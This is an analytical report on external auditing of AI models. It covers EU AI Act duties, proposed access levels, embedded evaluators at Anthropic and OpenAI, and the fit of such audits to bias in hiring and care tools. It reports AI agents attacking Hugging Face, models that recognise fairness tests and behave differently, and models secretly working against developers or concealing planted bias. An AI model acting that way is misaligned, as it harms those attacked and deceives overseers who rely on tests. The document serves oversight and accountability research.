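Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice or show in another way that they meet their duties. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories must give independent external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week.

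The Code does not specify what access is appropriate. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of the information provided | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Black-box | System prompt, topics left out of training, list of safeguards | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
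| AL2, state of the art | Grey-box | The developer's test methods, sample sizes and margins of error | A model with much greater capabilities |
| AL3, more innovative | White-box | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data, controlled searches of the data | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The proposal is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Evaluators running these tests look for the most a model can do, so they may want a version that never refuses and has its safety filters switched off. A bias auditor usually needs the model as the institution uses it. For the employment service's tool, that means the model with the vendor's prompt and filters, and the settings the service uses.

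The order of the levels also suits some bias audits poorly. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, more queries improved estimates of a fairness gap much more than deeper access did. An auditor with AL1 access and 20,000 matched applications could therefore measure a gap better than an auditor with AL3 access and only 200. None of the levels includes the employment service's records, which show what happened to real jobseekers.

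AL3 would be most useful for finding out whether somebody had planted a bias, or where in training it came from. Its controlled searches would give auditors access close to what the successful teams had in the 2025 auditing game. The shared vocabulary could also help vendors and deployers state in a contract what they expect from a developer. They would need to add group-level test results, because the proposal's lists mostly cover dangerous knowledge and safeguards.

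### Whether the duties are too weak or too heavy

Critics of self-assessment point out that a vendor chooses its own measures, judges its own results and profits from a favourable answer. The Act's defence in recital 125 is that professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with this kind of risk, so the EU should limit their role at first. Authorities can also inspect the vendor's evidence later and fine the vendor. New York requires an outside auditor, and the resulting audit could still be incapable of revealing bias, which gives this defence some support. But later inspection deters vendors only if they expect it, which is doubtful while member states are still setting up their national authorities.

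Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, raise an objection that also applies to outside audits. They describe a US health algorithm that predicted patients' future costs to decide who should get extra care. It underestimated Black patients' needs because less had been spent on them than on other patients with comparable illnesses. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

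The employment service could make the same mistake if its tool ranked jobseekers by how likely employers were to hire them. The predictions might be equally accurate for every group and still pass employers' discrimination on to jobseekers. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages deployers to involve affected groups only "where appropriate". They want public contracts to guarantee independent testing, and audits to record who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. Their proposals would help here, because the assessment that Article 27 already requires could include these questions about the objective.

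The opposite complaint is that the duties cost too much. The EU partly accepted this complaint in the July amendments, which describe the burden as "heavier than expected". Deployers can now reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the AI Office has to provide a questionnaire for the rest. The European Commission points to its original estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

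The EU's stated reasons for the delay are missing technical standards and late preparations by member states. These reasons justify giving companies more time, but not dropping the search for bias. Paired tests of hiring tools cost little in model fees, though staff time and documentation would cost more. Discrimination law still applies, but a jobseeker who suspects a hiring tool is biased can't yet rely on the vendor having the records that the Act will require.

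## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, with access to material that customers and vendors don't get. This is probably the deepest access outsiders now have to closed models. The evaluators are assessing whether the companies could lose control of their AI systems, not whether the models treat job applicants or patients equally.

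In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to embedded outside evaluators, after details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving these evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

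### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Its six members use company computers and have a workspace at Anthropic. They have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

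Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. METR therefore examines the evidence and reports its conclusions to the public.

This requires the public to trust METR a great deal. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different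 conclusion, but outside experts can't see the evidence to check METR's interpretation.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust, which they can't do with most vendors' statements about bias testing.

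The access also changed what METR concluded. In its October review of another part of Anthropic's risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But examples withheld from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on its assignment, each will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

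| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Catastrophic risks, including those from AI that does AI research | Internal tools and systems, almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and some staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
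| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, and transcripts of earlier runs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
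| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In every case, the evaluator works inside the company with the company's permission. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

METR is funded by donors and has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes significant use of free access to their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

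Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report.

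Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx wants evaluators to interview staff because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

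Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The team can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told them that OpenAI had released a model despite finding that it treated men and women differently, they would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the test results, to publish that claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

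EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Nightingale researchers think these limits might prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, given Transluce's own description.

Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach under much tighter terms. They had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their findings. An investigator looking into a biased model under such terms could read about its past behaviour but could not run paired tests.

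### Whether any of this work covers bias

None of the five assignments in the table is about bias in hiring, care or public administration. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications since 2023, covers subjects such as sabotage, AI agents' abilities and the monitoring of agents inside companies, but includes nothing on unequal treatment in those three fields.

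The existing evaluations come closest to covering a bias that someone has planted and trained a model to conceal. Transluce is checking OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Either might notice a model that secretly promoted a political party. They are much less likely to notice an unintended difference like the one Rickman found in Gemma's care summaries, because the model is not deceiving anyone and each summary looks normal.

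The evaluators' reasons for wanting deep access also apply only partly to bias. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. But a council's residents are affected only by models that the council's vendor can use, so testing a finished model is usually soon enough for them. Apollo Research also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. This concern does apply to bias, since Vohra and Ravikiran found that models, when asked, often identified side-by-side comparisons of identical candidates as fairness tests.

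In another respect, bias would be an easier subject for these evaluators than their current one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies premature. Companies rarely make standard safety claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

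Auditors have established ways to measure unequal treatment. For example, a company could claim that swapping the person's sex in a care note changes how often its model mentions health needs by less than one percentage point. Anyone with the model and enough notes could check that claim, though people would still disagree about which attributes to test and what thresholds to set.

### What a wider scope would allow

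An embedded evaluator whose remit included bias could investigate several things that outsiders can only guess at.

An evaluator working inside a company may be able to find out when a bias entered a model. Gao and colleagues suggested that training after the initial stage had made hiring models favour Black and female names, but they could not test this on closed models. An evaluator with checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, could run the same matched résumés through each one. If the gap was 0.2 points after initial training and 2 points after the developer tuned the model with human ratings, the tuning would be the likely cause, and the evaluator could look through the ratings for an explanation.

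The evaluator could also investigate whether a closed model's internals give early warning of bias, which researchers have so far studied only in open models. Goodfire's staff, who will already be examining the internals of OpenAI's models, would be well placed to do this.

An outside evaluator could also check developers' claims about their own fairness more easily. If OpenAI could provide the data without exposing its users, an evaluator inside the company could verify OpenAI's estimate of political bias in ChatGPT's answers and calculate the rate among political answers alone. The evaluator could also find out how many versions of a bias test the company tried before publishing one.

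The models' raw written reasoning would be useful but hard to interpret. It sometimes reveals a bias, as it did for Wang and colleagues' auditing agent, but the explanations that Karvonen and Marks collected did not. An evaluator could treat suspicious reasoning as a lead, but its absence wouldn't show that a model is unbiased.

Redaction might damage a bias audit less than it damages METR's current work. A difference between summaries about men and women would not help a competitor build a better model, so the company would have little commercial reason to hide the figure, though it might be embarrassing. The company would have a stronger case for redacting the cause, for instance if the cause lay in the details of its training data. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models would also matter little, because councils and hospitals don't use those models.

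An evaluator with access to everything OpenAI has still could not establish whether Newcastle's care notes treat men and women equally, because the notes also depend on the prompt used by the vendor, Beam. An application normally sends its system prompt with each request, so the developer's servers may receive the vendor's instructions, but contracts and privacy rules may prevent the developer from keeping them or showing them to an evaluator. If a vendor tunes an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer sees the result.

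An evaluator at OpenAI would also lack the deployer's records, such as the council's templates and case records or an employer's cut-off score. The evaluator could write a typical prompt and test it on invented residents, but the test would rest on a guess about how the product works.

The agreements in the table cover only two developers. A council whose version of Magic Notes runs on Google's Gemini would learn nothing about its own product from an evaluation of OpenAI's models.

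### Who appoints and checks the evaluator

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

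Social ties could well make an evaluator more lenient, but METR's financial independence offers some protection. It doesn't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, whereas auditors of hiring tools in New York are usually paid by the companies that need the audits. METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

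Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't expel its regulator after a bad report, but METR has access only as long as Anthropic consents, and any evaluator admitted under a voluntary pledge also depends on the company's consent. The White House accord commits companies to working with independent evaluators, but a company that can choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms can meet that commitment while giving fairly little access. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfil the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

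Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for a stronger system in January 2026, before either company had embedded evaluators. They want auditors to examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions. Auditors would also state how much confidence each audit justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best audits at the time, as the starting point for advanced AI in general. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. METR's access at Anthropic goes some way towards AAL-2. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because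 each covers only a few questions.

The levels suit an audit for planted bias better than one for an unintended gap between groups. A developer that had planted a bias would have reason to deceive the auditor, so the audit would have to rule out deception. An auditor checking a released model for an unintended gap can test it through an ordinary customer account, without relying on the developer's word.

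To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose several rules:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
- Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People who moved between a company and an auditor would have to wait before working on that company's audits.
- Auditors, companies and others would look for ways to pay for audits that make the auditor less dependent on the company.

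OpenAI's pilot protocols already provide for cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Transluce will also document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its access easier to compare with that of other evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. New York's experience is a good argument for something like this, because the city doesn't approve the auditors of hiring tools and one published audit used randomly generated scores.

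Accreditation could also leave too few auditors, or auditors who are too similar. Several of the framework's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. They know the subject well, but an accrediting body staffed by the same group of people might set standards that suit tests for dangerous capabilities and exclude people who understand employment or social care. Brundage and colleagues suggest specialist endorsements for auditors, and an endorsement for auditing unequal treatment could reduce that risk.

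Bias could fall within the framework, which covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes errors by unreliable systems that harm other people, and a care summary that omits a woman's health needs could be such an error. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A hospital would benefit more if the requirement also covered the vendor that adapts the model.

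Legislation on advanced AI has so far focused on catastrophic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess these risks, which the Act defines in terms of mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. A hiring model's slight bias towards one group would fall far outside that definition.

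### A few insiders or many outsiders

Embedded evaluators can't check the models in every setting where institutions use them, however much access they have. Six people working for four months have about 100 person-weeks. If auditing a product took one person two weeks, they could cover about 50 products by doing nothing else. In late 2025, more than 100 councils were piloting just one product, Magic Notes, each with its own templates.

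Outsiders can cover far more products, although each outsider learns less. Suppose 100 councils each gave their note-taking tool 200 pairs of invented recordings that differed only in the resident's sex, and checked whether each summary mentioned a given need. If the summaries differed on this in 10% of pairs, a single council could reliably detect a gap between the sexes only if it was about 6 percentage points or more. Together, the councils could detect an average gap of about 0.6 points. But the average could hide a large gap at one council, as pooled audits can in New York. None of the councils could tell whether the model or Beam's prompt had caused a gap.

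Audits done from outside a company are also easier to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Another researcher can rerun a test that uses a published set of matched résumés and find a mistake in it, but only Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence in METR's November assessment.

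Outsiders also ask questions that a small team in San Francisco might not think of. Roy and colleagues tested surnames from India's Scheduled Castes because they were studying Indian jobs. A care worker might notice that a tool handles one dialect badly, or that its template has no place for a need common among older women.

For the biases institutions are most likely to face, many modest audits of working products would therefore probably achieve more than a few deep audits of the underlying models. Goyal and colleagues' measurements of fairness gaps also support this conclusion. Deep access is most useful when someone may have planted a bias, or when outsiders have found a gap and need to know its cause.

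The two could work together if evaluators had a duty to follow up on outsiders' findings. A council that found a gap in its notes could ask Beam to repeat the test without its own prompt and template. If the gap remained, Beam could refer the test to an evaluator at OpenAI, who would run it on earlier checkpoints and look for a cause in the training data. The evaluator would need the right to tell the council at least whether the bias came from the model, even if OpenAI redacted the explanation.
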